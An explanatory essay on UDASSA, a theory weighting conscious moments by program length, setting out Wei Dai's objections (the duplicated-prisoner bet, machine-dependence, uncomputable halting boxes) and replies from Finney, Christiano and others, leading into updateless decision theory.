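# Wei Dai's objections to UDASSA, a theory of how much each conscious moment counts

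## What UDASSA says and the case for it

UDASSA is a theory of anthropic reasoning, the part of philosophy concerned with what you can infer from being the particular observer you are. The name combines its two components, the "universal distribution" and the "absolute self-selection assumption". Under UDASSA, every brief moment of conscious experience has a weight, which depends on how short a computer program can produce that moment. This weight is the chance of finding yourself in that moment. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes on decision theory, came up with the idea on an internet mailing list in the late 1990s but later gave it up.

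Dai returned briefly to the subject in November 2025. Dai (2025), *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, lists the problems bearing on AI risk that he had spent years trying to make clear to himself and others. Readers of an earlier post, *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), had asked him for examples. UDASSA appears under "Problems with specific philosophical and alignment ideas", alongside utilitarianism and Solomonoff induction, with no argument attached. The entry most likely links to *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, a page where Dai reposted his 2007 objections, because that page's record of incoming links includes the 2025 list. The page also covers a version of a decision theory that has its own entry on the list, so the link may come from that entry instead. Readers who want Dai's objections to UDASSA still have to go to his 2007 messages, which make little sense without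 an understanding of the theory he was leaving behind.

### Being one observer among many

Suppose one cosmological theory predicts a universe with a billion observers and another predicts one with a trillion. Ordinary probability theory doesn't settle whether the fact that you exist and see what you see favours either theory, because a complete description of a universe could list every person in it without identifying which one is you. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the self-sampling assumption, on which you should reason as if you were picked at random from the observers in some suitable class. To apply it, you need to give each observer a probability of being picked. A one-in-ten chance each seems fair for ten observers, but equal chances are impossible for infinitely many, and it is unclear what probability to give creatures that only doubtfully count as observers.

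UDASSA takes its odds from the theory of computation. Imagine a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it the results of coin flips as its input. Now and then the flips will happen to spell out a working program. The chance that they begin with one particular program of n bits is 2^−n. Add up those chances for every program that makes the machine U print a given string of bits x, and you have the measure of x under the universal distribution:

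m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p for which U(p) = x

Here |p| is the length of p in bits. In the standard construction, no program can be the beginning of a longer one, which keeps the measures of all strings from adding up to more than 1. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so short programs dominate the sum. Hal Finney, a cryptographer who became the theory's main expositor, gives a rule of thumb in *Summary of UDASSA* that the measure of a string is roughly one half raised to the power of its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a large measure because a short loop prints them, while a million random coin flips have a tiny one because any program that prints them more or less has to contain them. A computer can approximate m(x) but can't calculate it exactly, and the values depend on which universal machine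 you pick.

The main argument for using the universal distribution is that it "dominates" its rivals. Finney describes it as lying within a constant factor of any other distribution, which is a little too strong. The universal distribution never assigns a string less than some fixed fraction of what a computable rival assigns it, but it can assign much more. In a short wiki entry on the theory, Christopher King and Yoav Ravid more carefully say that the likelihood ratio against another sampling assumption has a bound that depends only on how complicated that assumption is. So if some simple rival were the right way to weigh observers, someone using UDASSA would be wrong by a limited factor.

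The remaining part of UDASSA, the absolute self-selection assumption, applies to observer-moments instead of whole lives. An observer-moment is one moment of one observer's consciousness, short enough that nothing perceptibly changes within it. Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA* explains that an observer-moment can have a measure because scanning a brain at an instant and encoding the result in some standard format gives a string of bits. Under the assumption, you should reason as if your present observer-moment were drawn at random from all observer-moments, with probability proportional to measure. The chance of being x is then m(x) divided by the sum of m over every string that encodes an observer-moment.

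The draw is a way of assigning weights and does not describe an event, though Finney at first pictured it as a process in time. In a message to the mailing list on 27 January 1999, he complained that his consciousness would have to spend an instant in Hal Finney, then jump back to a slave in ancient Rome, then on to a bug-eyed alien. Dai replied the next day that nothing jumps. He said that Finney's consciousness is in Finney in 1999, and that even its apparent flow from one moment to the next is an illusion.

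### Four candidate measures

The previous summer, Dai (1998) had set out the options in *possibilities for I and Q*. He wanted a set I of all observer-moments and a probability measure Q over it. He put off adding a theory of identity, which would link one moment to the next and so give probabilities for what "I will observe". He argued that nobody could test those probabilities, because people have only their present experience and memory to go on.

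He offered four candidates. The one that became UDASSA, called the string measure here, treats observer-moments as finite strings of bits and gives each its measure under the universal distribution. A closely related candidate assigns weight to the machine's inputs, the programs that print observer-moments, instead of its outputs. It gives the same probabilities for what you are observing now, and Dai thought it might combine more easily with a theory of identity.

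The remaining two measures start from worlds. A world w has a universal-distribution weight, and an observer-moment is an entry in that world, identified by w and an index number. The first, which we can call the undivided measure, gives each observer-moment in w the full weight of w. The second, the divided measure, gives each one the weight of w divided by N(w), the number of observer-moments in w.

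Dai discarded the undivided measure at once, and an example shows why. Suppose world A has a 10-bit program and 4 observer-moments, while world B has a 20-bit program and 2^30 observer-moments, about a billion. B has about a thousandth of A's weight. But the observer-moments in A have a combined measure of 4 × 2^−10, or 2^−8, while those in B have 2^30 × 2^−20, or 2^10. You should then be about 262,000 times more confident of being in B. A few more bits of program can raise a population from a billion to a number with a billion digits. For any world, a slightly longer program describes another with so many more observer-moments that their combined measure is far larger. These combined measures have no finite total, so they can't be used as the weights for a random draw.

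Dividing by N(w) fixes this. The observers in A now share a total of 2^−10 and those in B share 2^−20, however many there are. But the division requires counting observer-moments. It makes no sense if a world contains infinitely many of them, and in a finite world the result depends on who qualifies as an observer. Counting insects, for example, would shrink every human's share.

The string measure needs no such count, since the machine determines the measure of each string. Worlds still matter indirectly, because the shortest program for a string as long and intricate as a brain state probably generates a world in which that brain exists, then picks out the brain state and prints it, rather than spelling the string out. The second part of the program is called the locator. If the world takes 10 bits to generate and the locator takes 20, the whole program has 30 bits and contributes 2^−10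 × 2^−20 = 2^−30 to the observer-moment's measure, about one part in a billion.

When all the observers in a world are equally hard to find, this comes to much the same as dividing. Picking one of N equal things takes about log₂ N bits, and 2^(−log₂ N) is 1/N. The measures separate when some observers are easier to find than others. Take the 10-bit world with 4 observer-moments again, and suppose that their locators have 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits:

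| Observer-moment | Locator | String measure | Divided measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 bit | 2^−11 | 2^−12 |
| b | 2 bits | 2^−12 | 2^−12 |
| c | 3 bits | 2^−13 | 2^−12 |
| d | 3 bits | 2^−13 | 2^−12 |

Both columns add up to 2^−10, but on the string measure you are four times as likely to be a as to be d, even if they differ only in location. The unequal weights also allow the string measure to work in an infinite world, because locators of 1, 2, 3 bits and so on have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1.

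In a realistic world, most possible locators point at rock or empty space, so the observers share only part of their world's weight. Emptiness therefore also reduces the observers' weight, which it never does on the divided measure.

In that message, Dai noted that the string measure was less sensitive to the definition of an observer and that the divided measure might have a more intuitive interpretation, but he did not choose between them.

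### The counting program

An obvious objection to theories of this kind is that very short programs can produce everything. A program that prints 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on in binary forever is among the shortest there are, and it eventually prints the encoding of every possible mind, including yours. If short programs carry the most weight, it seems you should conclude that you are part of a counter's output and that the physical world you think you see isn't there.

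Dai's answer was to count the information needed to find the mind as well as the information needed to produce it. Finney (1999), summarising the proposal in *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*, said that the mind in the counter's output is buried in an unimaginable amount of garbage, and that saying where it is takes a huge amount of information. Suppose that an observer-moment is a string of 100 bits (a real one would be vastly longer) and that the counter is a 5-bit program. The string's position in the count is the string itself, so specifying that position takes about 100 bits. The total is about 105 bits, no better than writing the string out directly. The 30-bit route through a lawful world gives the observer-moment about 2^75 times as much weight, or roughly 4 × 10^22 times.

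Finney applied the same reasoning to a more physical case, asking whether a vat of water the size of a brain is thinking. Every region of the water as big as a neuron contains billions of molecules, and billions of collisions occur there in the time a neuron takes to fire. If you ignore nearly all of these collisions and choose the rest carefully, you can find a pattern identical to the firing of someone's neurons as he thinks. On Dai's approach, the locator has to select those collisions, and Finney thought a program that could do this would amount to a full neural simulation. The water therefore contributes almost nothing to the measure of that mind.

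I think this is the most attractive part of the theory, because it bears on a puzzle unrelated to random draws. Finney (1999), in *Computability of consciousness*, laid out three claims that look true but can't all be: which program a physical system is running is a matter of interpretation, running the right program creates a conscious being, and whether a given conscious being exists is an objective matter. Someone who holds all three has to admit that, under some interpretation, a couch contains the mind of Albert Einstein. Finney preferred to give up the claim about interpretation. Reading Einstein's thoughts off the couch takes an enormously elaborate mapping, while reading them off his brain takes a simple one, and program length measures the difference. The difference is one of degree, with the brain contributing a great deal to Einstein's measure and the couch almost nothing. Dai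 presented his approach in June 1999 as a theory of consciousness that doesn't need to define what it is for matter to "instantiate" a computation. Finney (1999), in *Re: Qualia and the Galactic Loony Bin*, found the approach promising but doubted that many philosophers would accept an account of consciousness that involves multiple universes.

Copies need no special rule. If a world contains two identical brain states, each with a 20-bit locator, then two programs print the string and its measure doubles, from 2^−30 to 2^−29. In *consciousness based on information or computation?*, Dai (1999) imagines one computer running a conscious AI program and a second that does no computation of its own but saves a copy of the first one's state after every step. He asks whether the second adds to the measure of the AI's experience. If consciousness depends on computation, it should not, because there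 is only one computation. Under the string measure it seems that it should, because a locator can read the same string off either machine.

### Finney's 2005 statement and its predictions

The view got its name on 10 July 2005 in *UD + ASSA* (Finney, 2005), a reply to a request for members of the mailing list to sum up their favourite theories. Finney's theory had two parts. The universal distribution was his ontology, or account of what exists. He held that only "information objects" exist, including integers, programs, universes and observer-moments, and that each has a measure. The self-selection assumption was roughly his epistemology, which he summarized as "You are more likely to be a high measure information object." He admitted that this was the weaker half.

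Taken literally, that sentence implies that you are probably the number 3, because the number 3 has a far shorter program than any person. Finney saw this problem and proposed comparing measures only among objects of about our own nature and complexity. That seems reasonable, but it brings back some of the vagueness about who counts as an observer that the string measure had seemed to avoid.

Finney wanted the theory to make predictions, and here he and Dai had already disagreed. Dai had compared the theory to a deal of cards in 1999. Once you have seen your hand, the odds behind the deal won't help you play it, though they do help to explain why you hold those cards. In the same way, a high measure could explain why you are a human and not a bug-eyed alien, but since you already know who you are, it could not tell you anything new. Finney replied that explanation and prediction are not so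 different, and that one confirmed prediction about something nobody had yet observed would be dramatic evidence. Five days after naming the view he gave a list. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, first went through the theory's difficulties and then set these against them:

- The physical laws and starting conditions of our universe should fit into a fairly simple program.
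- The universe should not be much bigger than it has to be for humans to exist in it.
- No much simpler program should produce observers nearly as easily.
- Aliens should not vastly outnumber humans, and neither should conscious animals.
- The whole future should not contain vastly more people than are alive today.
- If minds can be shrunk or greatly speeded up, we should be surprised to find ourselves among them, unless they are numerous enough to make up for it.
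- We should almost never find ourselves in a human observer-moment of freakishly low measure, such as that of a million-year-old caveman.

Finney called these very powerful predictions for so simple a model. They are bold, but not all of them support UDASSA in particular. Anyone who gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs should expect simple physical laws, and the divided measure also gives those worlds more weight. The predictions about aliens, animals and future people come from treating you as a random draw from all observers. If nearly all observers were aliens, the draw would probably have picked an alien. Any theory that treats you as a typical observer will make similar predictions, and Dai's point about the cards, if it is right, counts against all such theories.

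The predictions about the size of the universe and about small, fast minds are different, because they depend on the locator. Doubling a universe's volume adds about one bit to every locator in it, which halves each observer's measure. A mind that takes up less space and time also needs a longer locator, so it has less measure too. These are the two predictions on which UDASSA differs from its rivals, and neither is easy to check. No one has observed a speeded-up mind. A bigger universe doesn't reduce the total measure of its observers if it holds proportionally more of them, so the size prediction counts only against universes that are large and mostly empty. Ours seems to be like that, but no one knows whether it is emptier than it has to be.

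### Christiano's rediscovery

Paul Christiano, now known for his work on AI alignment, arrived at the same theory in April 2011 without having heard of it. Christiano (2011), in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, began from the usual two-step procedure, in which you favour simple universes and then, within each universe, count the beings who share your experiences. He proposed to drop the second step and apply the preference for simplicity to experiences directly. In the terms of 1998, this is a move from something like the divided measure to the string measure. (Christiano writes of computations and the causal relationships that make up a thought, where Dai's message had strings, but he came to regard the two ideas as exactly the same.)

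His reasons were practical. He had found his earlier way of reasoning about simulated minds "wildly inconsistent". You can split a computer down the middle and call the halves two computers, so it is hard to say how many minds it is running. If a mind's measure depends on how hard it is to specify, doubling the number of copies can make each copy one bit harder to specify, leaving their total measure unchanged. He also worried about infinite universes, where counting copies fails because everyone has infinitely many. Description length still gives a definite answer there to how much of you there is, and it explains why you aren't a brain that chance fluctuations threw together for a moment.

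Christiano also thought quantum mechanics could give him a reason to reject the theory. Under the Born rule, the probability of each measurement result is the square of a quantity called its amplitude. He hoped that the number of ways to specify an observer-moment within the quantum description of the universe would follow the same squares, which would explain the rule. Otherwise, he would tentatively reject this version of the theory.

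In the comments, one reader asked Christiano whether he should expect ten heads in a row more often than a jumbled sequence, since ten heads is simpler to describe. Christiano said no, because the shortest description of his experience runs through a lawful universe, whose laws determine how the coins land. A program that favoured ten heads would need an extra instruction to override those laws, which would make it longer. Another reader questioned whether "this universe, and look here" is the shortest description of a mind, and asked whether general relativity and quantum mechanics are really implicit in the mental state of Socrates. The reader suggested that in a big enough universe, the directions for finding a mind might take as many bits as the mind itself. Or there might be a third kind of program, which generates a much smaller world, quite unlike ours, with just enough in it to account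 for a person's thoughts.

Earlier in the thread, Christiano had said that describing a brain directly would be spectacularly complex. That is surely right, but it settles only the comparison with a direct description. Finney had argued along the same lines by 2005, saying that the part that generates the world and the part that finds the observer can each be short compared with a program hard-wired to produce one specific observer. He called it a "guess" that no other program so short could produce an observer-moment. The answer to the counting program depends on this guess, as do the predictions about the size of the universe and about small, fast minds. The guess is plausible, but nobody in these exchanges proved it.

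Dai also commented on Christiano's post, saying that the two of them seemed to have many similar ideas. He pointed Christiano to Finney's summary and said that UDASSA had been his own main approach to anthropic reasoning until he gave it up for a decision theory. Christiano added a note to his post crediting Dai with the idea, and thought it a shame that the arguments for it were not better known.

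## Should a choice follow the probability of your own experience?

Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, describes a bet where he would not follow the probabilities UDASSA gives for his being in one situation or another, although it seems natural to bet according to them.

A mad scientist has scanned your brain, destroying it, and now runs you as a computer simulation. You have no hope of escape, but he will support your spouse and children if you win a game. He throws a fair ten-sided die, numbered 0 to 9, and you guess whether it landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 duplicates of you before you answer. The simulations are identical and deterministic, so every copy gives the same answer.

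Dai treats each way the die can land as a separate universe. Nine of the ten universes contain one copy of him each, and the tenth, where the die landed on 0, contains 91. Dai would answer "no", even though, if every copy has the same measure, he has a 91/100 chance of being in the tenth universe, which seems to favor "yes". Answering "no" gets his family supported in nine universes instead of one, and the number of copies of him guessing makes no difference to them.

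With k copies in the universe where the die lands on 0, the chance of being there is k/(k + 9). With nine copies, the chance is 1/2, and the scientist can bring it as close to 1 as he wants by adding more. But "no" remains nine times as good for the family however many copies he makes.

Dai also had an explanation for why the self-selection assumption seems right. Nobody has ever copied a mind, so the measure of your own experience has always been strictly proportional to the measure of the outcomes that your choices affect, and using either one has led to the same choices. If minds were copied, the two measures would no longer be proportional, and Dai would then choose by the measure of the outcomes.

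### The replies on the mailing list

Finney asked why the copies had to be identical. If they ran for hours or days after the duplication, they would become 91 different people, and he found it compelling that you would then probably be one of the 91. Dai said he had made the copies identical only to avoid deciding what the scientist does when the copies disagree. He accepted that the probability was intuitively appealing in Finney's version.

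Finney then made a stronger point, that even with 91 different people, you would still want to ignore the 0.91 and answer for your family's sake. Most people would agree that the probability is correct in that case, so ignoring it can't show that it is incorrect. Finney suspected that the thought experiment was flawed. Dai wasn't sure he had understood Finney, but he thought the flaw lay in the self-selection assumption. If we end up ignoring the probability, he asked, "why bother?", since we can always choose correctly by thinking directly about the measures of outcomes.

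Finney is right that the game doesn't refute the 0.91. Dai replies with a different claim, that nobody needs this probability, which holds only if you can "always" choose without it. A single bet shows only that you sometimes can. To drop the probability altogether, you need a method that handles every bet.

Another member of the list responded to "why bother?" with the doomsday argument. If humanity has a long future, most people will live later than we do, so finding yourself this early seems to be evidence that the future is short. The question is how long humanity will last, with no bet involved, and the self-selection assumption appears to help answer it.

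Stathis Papaioannou pointed out that the scientist duplicates you but not your family. The problem would change if he duplicated them too, or if you enjoyed the prize yourself. The universe where the die landed on 0 would then have 91 families to support, or 91 prisoners to enjoy the prize, against nine in all the other universes combined. Dai's method also gives "yes" in these cases, if you care about the number of beneficiaries.

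*Anthropic probabilities answering different questions*, an essay on puzzles of this kind, contrasts two sorts of utilitarian. Total utilitarians add up everyone's welfare, so they do best by working out where most of the copies are, while average utilitarians do best by working out which universe they are in. If the scientist duplicates the families, a total utilitarian should answer "yes", because 91 families outnumber nine. An average utilitarian should still answer "no", because that answer makes the average family better off in nine universes out of ten. The two agree on all the facts about the game and differ only in what they value.

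### Keeping the 0.91 or denying it

Commenters on Dai's repost, *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, defended UDASSA in two incompatible ways. One thought the 0.91 might be correct and the mistake was in the payoffs, because the family gets paid once per universe, not once per copy. If each copy counts only its own share of the payment, "yes" is worth 0.91 × 1/91 = 0.01 of a payment and "no" is worth 0.09 × 1 = 0.09, which restores Dai's nine-to-one ratio in favor of "no".

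But the calculation now uses the 91 twice, once to raise the probability and once to shrink the payoff, so it cancels out. The calculation also needs a rule that each copy may claim only one ninety-first of the credit. UDASSA contains no such rule, and the rule isn't obviously right. The copies all answer alike, so you could just as well say that your answer decides whether the family gets the whole payment. A copy who reasoned that way, using the same 0.91, would compare 0.91 with 0.09 and answer "yes". Someone who uses this defence therefore keeps the probability but concedes that it doesn't settle the choice.

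Stuart Armstrong makes a more general form of the point in *Anthropic decision theory*. People who follow rival rules for anthropic probability can calculate different probabilities and still always make the same decision. Agreeing on the probabilities also doesn't settle the decision, because decision theories differ on whether you may take into account that your copies will choose as you do.

Another commenter on Dai's repost accepted the 0.91, but only as your own probability. Nobody has copied your family or the scientist, so for them the chance of a 0 is still 10%. You will never experience the outcome, so it seems natural to use their probability rather than yours. That may well be right, but it is also what Dai recommended.

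The opposite defence is that UDASSA never gave 0.91. Picking out one clone among 90 takes about 6.5 more bits (log₂ 90), so each copy has roughly a ninetieth of the measure you would have had alone. Together, the 91 copies have about as much measure as one uncopied prisoner. The chance that the die landed on 0 therefore stays at about 0.1, and acting on your own odds also serves your family's interests.

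This only works if copying lengthens every locator by the full 6.5 bits. If the 91 locators are each b bits longer than an uncopied prisoner's, the chance that the die landed on 0 is:

91 × 2^−b / (91 × 2^−b + 9)

| Extra bits in each copy's locator | Chance of a 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.39 |
| 6.5 | 0.10 |

Someone who bets by this probability would switch from "yes" to "no" between three and four extra bits, and it is strange for a family's income to depend on that difference. The scientist might also put the copies where short locators are enough to find them. The commenter who treated the 0.91 as a fact about you alone doubted that exact copies always add measure, but thought some situations could still increase it. So the second defence gives up the 0.91 and gets the right answer in Dai's game, but Dai could bring the conflict back by changing how the scientist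 arranges the copies.

Rice's wiki page *UDASSA* describes the same uncertainty in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. If all three possible wakings are equally hard to specify, the chance of heads is 1/3. But if one bit specifies the coin and the tails wakings need a second bit for the day, half of all bit strings lead to heads, and the chance is 1/2. Rice was unsure which answer UDASSA gives.

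Rice also suggests that UDASSA may give neither answer. Beauty can't tell the wakings apart, so they are the same string, and UDASSA assigns that string a single measure, which doesn't show how the coin landed. The same is true of Dai's prisoner, who has the same experience in all ten universes. To get either 0.91 or 0.1, you have to work out how much of his observer-moment's measure comes from programs that print it by running through the universe with the 0. Dai's 1998 proposal to put the weight on programs would allow this calculation, but a measure on strings alone does not.

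### Which copy should you expect to be?

In the 2007 discussion, Youness Ayaita agreed with Dai about the die game but still thought self-selection was useful for answering "What will I experience next?", which is what you want to know when you make a measurement. In 2011, Dai argued that UDASSA doesn't answer that question either.

Dai was replying to Christiano, who wanted to turn facts about copies into odds that a human brain can weigh, such as a 50% chance of remaining yourself and a 50% chance of becoming your copy. But UDASSA doesn't link one observer-moment to the next. Suppose someone copies you at time 0 and then copies the copy at time 1. At time 2 there are three of you. UDASSA can weight all three, but it doesn't determine whether you should expect to be the original with probability 1/2 or 1/3.

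If you calculate step by step, your chance of being the original at time 2 is 1/2. You have an even chance of remaining the original at time 0, and nothing happens to the original after that, so the two copies at time 2 have a chance of 1/4 each. If you instead draw at random from the three moments at time 2, and they have equal measure, your chance of being the original is 1/3. The three measures don't determine which calculation to use.

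Jesse Mazer had already suggested a way to connect moments during the die game discussion. Think of each observer-moment A as a tank of water, with its measure P(A) as the amount of water inside. The share of its water that A pumps into another tank B is the probability P(A → B) that B will be your next experience. Mazer required the level in every tank to stay constant, so that as much water flows in as flows out:

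P(B) = Σ P(A) × P(A → B), summed over every moment A

Dai's example shows how demanding this is. If the three tanks at time 2 hold equal amounts, and all their water comes from the two tanks at time 1, then the original's tank at time 1 has to hold half as much as the copy's, even though the second copying hasn't happened yet. If the two tanks at time 1 hold equal amounts instead, the three at time 2 must hold unequal amounts. UDASSA gets its measures from program lengths, and there is no obvious reason those measures would meet this requirement. Mazer, who called the scheme a "pet theory", also needed a theory of consciousness to settle which moments are similar enough to follow which.

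A defender of UDASSA can say that the question has no answer because there is no such thing as "remaining" yourself or "becoming" your copy. On this view, there are only the three moments, each with a measure, and you should choose using those measures without linking the moments together. Dai described this as the "pure" UDASSA position. It fits his 1999 remark to Finney that nothing jumps from one moment to the next.

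The position is consistent, but it makes the theory much less useful, because people know how to weigh odds only when the odds are about what will happen to them. Christiano had accepted part of this loss, saying that he didn't understand continuity of experience or identity and so would not try to be selfish. Someone who stops expecting to be one copy or another and chooses by the weights of outcomes is already close to Dai's alternative.

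### Choosing without asking which one you are

Dai had outlined that alternative more than six years before the die game, in *no need for anthropic reasoning* (Dai, 2001). He began with the problem of deciding who belongs in the class of observers from which you are supposedly a random draw. He imagined an oracle, a machine without consciousness built to promote a goal such as social welfare by answering questions. Most proposed definitions of the class exclude the oracle, so it can't treat itself as a random member.

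It can still choose its answers. It simulates all possible worlds and finds every instance of itself that has significant measure and is about to answer the same question. For each possible answer, it works out roughly what would happen if all those instances gave it, and then it gives the answer with the best overall result. Dai thought that people could do the same. When you have to bet on a coin that has already landed, there are instances of you with the same experience in worlds with heads and in worlds with tails. You can compare what happens if they all bet heads with what happens if they all bet tails, without asking how likely heads is.

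Jacques Mallah, a physicist on the list, objected that simulating worlds too perfectly would create conscious thoughts inside the oracle, even for a decision as minor as whether to buy one can of vegetables or two. More seriously, Mallah thought that any reasonable goal depends on conscious thoughts and how much measure they have, so you can't evaluate outcomes without first identifying and measuring those thoughts. Mallah also distinguished decision theory, which you use to choose what to do, from anthropic reasoning, which you use to find something out.

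Dai answered that the oracle was only an illustration, and that its builders could tell it to disregard any minds in its own simulations. He said a goal could concern any property of the whole structure of computation, conscious or not, and was unreasonable only if it was ill-defined, contradictory or self-defeating. He also rejected treating anthropic reasoning as separate from decision theory. Without a decision theory, he said, nothing constrains how you reason, and you "might as well believe anything" if it doesn't affect what you do.

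That last claim goes well beyond the die game. Someone worried by the doomsday argument wants to know how long humanity will last, even if they have no decision to make. Dai can reply that acting on the answer is a choice, which his method covers. This supports his view that they don't need the probability to choose, but it doesn't show that no correct probability exists.

The 2001 procedure is recognisably an early form of updateless decision theory, or UDT. Dai first described UDT, though not yet by that name, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009. His accounts of whether he left UDASSA before he had UDT seem to conflict. In his repost he says that he moved away from UDASSA "prior to UDT", but in his 2011 comment on Christiano's post, which Rice quotes, he says that he gave it up "in favor of UDT". The messages of September 2007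 show that he had left UDASSA nearly two years before he published UDT, so "UDT" in the comment is probably shorthand for the line of thought that led to the theory.

In the 2009 version, the agent is a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sense data, and returns an output. A possible world is a larger program that runs S. The agent examines the worlds it cares about, finds where they run S on X, and returns the output with the best expected consequences across all of them. *Another attempt to explain UDT* offers the slogan "You're all your copies at once." The die game becomes ten equally weighted worlds, nine of which run S once while the tenth runs it 91 times. Returning "no" gets the family supported in nine of them. The number of runs matters only if the agent's goal refers to it, as it might in Papaioannou's versions.

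UDT can also go against your experience when nobody has made any copies. In the "counterfactual mugging", a problem that Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin. On heads, Omega asks you for $100. On tails, it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Suppose you start with $100 and see the coin land heads. You now know that paying will gain you nothing, but an agent using UDT pays. An agent that would pay ends up with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while one that would refuse ends up with $100 either way. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, the two most common decision theories recommend refusing at this point, although under both theories it would have been worth agreeing beforehand to pay.

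A later version of UDT chooses a whole policy f, which gives an output for every possible input. This helps when copies with different inputs do best by giving different answers. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the expected utility of a policy as:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over every possible history E

Here M(f, E) is how likely the agent thinks the history E is if it adopts the policy f, and U(E) is how good that history would be. The agent finds the best policy without using its input, then looks up the action that policy assigns to that input. The formula contains no probability of being one copy rather than another.

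It does contain U, and Mallah's objection about measuring conscious thoughts still applies to U. Anyone who cares about people has to decide how much each of them counts, including whether 91 identical prisoners enjoying the same prize are 91 times as good as one. Dai has said that UDT converts problems of anthropic reasoning into ethical problems. He can now handle the die game without knowing how likely he is to be in any of the ten universes, but if the prisoners enjoy the prize themselves, he still has to decide how much to care about each copy.

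## Is there one correct measure?

Dai's way of playing the die game does not use the probability of being one copy or another, but it still needs weights for the ten universes. In that game, the weights come from a fair die. In general, anyone who chooses by outcomes has to decide how much each possible world counts. UDASSA takes these weights from the universal distribution and treats them as objective. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, argued that the universal distribution is a poor candidate for an objective measure, and that we do not need one.

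### The choice of machine

There are infinitely many universal Turing machines, and each has its own universal distribution. If one of these distributions is the objective measure, one machine must be uniquely suited to define it. Dai saw no reason to prefer any machine, and said we don't even know what such a reason might look like.

The distributions do have to agree up to a point. A universal machine U can run the programs of another machine V if you put an interpreter in front of them. If the interpreter has c bits, every program for V has a version for U that is c bits longer, so U gives each string at least 2^−c of the measure that V gives it. The same holds in the other direction, with an interpreter of d bits. So for every string x:

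2^−c ≤ m_U(x) / m_V(x) ≤ 2^d

Mathematicians say that the two distributions agree "up to a constant" because c and d don't depend on x, but these constants appear in exponents, so even small ones can make a large difference. Suppose V gives two observer-moments, x and y, the same measure, while U gives x the same measure as V does but needs 20 more bits than V to produce y. Then you are equally likely to be either under V, but 2^20 (about a million) times as likely to be x as y under U. If both interpreters are 20 bits long, the bound allows the machines to differ on such a comparison by a factor of up to 2^40, about a trillion.

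Finney had worried about this in 2005. If one machine makes heads more likely and another makes tails more likely, he wrote, they can't both be right, yet the probabilities we experience seem well defined. This suggested to him that one particular machine creates the multiverse. He hoped it would someday become obvious which machine was the "unit UTM", with all the others as variants of it. He granted that this might sound unlikely, but he had no better answer.

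The usual defence comes from Solomonoff induction, which uses the universal distribution to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that the choice of machine matters only when the sequence is short. Suppose you are deciding whether a sequence of bits is all zeros or comes from a fair coin, and your machine starts the all-zeros hypothesis 20 bits behind. Every zero you see doubles the odds in its favour, so the two are level after 20 zeros, and after 40 the all-zeros hypothesis is about a million times as likely. Rathmanner and Hutter add that you can lengthen a short sequence by putting what you already know in front of it.

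This works only if you choose the machine before you see the data. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) points out that on some "gruesome" machines, a string of zeros followed by ones is simpler than a string of zeros alone. However many zeros you have seen, some machine predicts a one next. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) explains why the order matters. If you fix two machines and then study an ever longer sequence, the complexities they assign to it, divided by its length, converge. If you start from one particular sequence and then choose the machines, the difference between their complexities "can be literally anything".

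In UDASSA an observer-moment is a complete string from the start, so no more bits will arrive to make the constant matter less. The lifetime of memories in your present moment helps you work out what sort of world you live in, but it doesn't help you compare your moment with an alien's, or tell which of two identical copies you are more likely to be, since both copies have the same memories. In the die game, three or four extra bits in a locator were enough to reverse a bet, and the constant between two machines can be much larger.

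Dai later listed the objectivity of complexity among his *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*. One commenter there thought it wrong to call complexity subjective because of the choice of machine. The commenter compared it to the speed of the sorting method Quicksort, which nobody calls subjective even though Quicksort's description doesn't specify a programming language. But computer scientists describe Quicksort's speed by how its running time grows as lists get longer. The time to sort one particular list does depend on the language, and UDASSA similarly has to weigh particular observer-moments.

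Sterkenburg allows that someone may find a good argument for a "most natural" machine, but notes that it would have to come from outside the existing theory, which justifies all the universal distributions equally. The main argument for the universal distribution was that it dominates its computable rivals, but every universal machine gives a distribution with that property, so dominance can't single one out. Anyone using the theory would also have to approximate the distribution on a real computer, and Neth argues that different approximations do not always converge, even with unlimited data.

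### A box that solves the halting problem

Dai next objected that computation is only a small part of mathematics. If structures that can't be computed might exist, a measure of everything that exists should give them some weight, but the universal distribution gives them none.

Dai (2005) had made the point two years earlier in *is induction unformalizable?*, with a story about aliens who offer to sell us sealed boxes that solve the halting problem. The boxes determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever, which no program can do in every case, and they answer one question an hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong with it. People are ready to buy, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud won't let them. Its programmers built it on UDASSA, which gives such a box zero probability, so the AI concludes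 that the sample has been right every time by chance.

Dai thought that enough evidence would change people's minds in this situation, so UDASSA doesn't fully capture how we learn from experience. In 2007 he warned that the story's lesson applies to real AIs. If we program UDASSA into an AI, it may be stuck with the idea that uncomputable phenomena can't exist, whatever it observes.

The aliens' world has zero measure, but the people in it still have some. A finite string can encode the experience of someone who has watched the box answer a thousand questions, and every finite string has some program that prints it. That program has to produce the box's answers without using a box, for example by containing a list of them. So all the measure of people who lived with a real box would come from computable worlds that looked the same to them.

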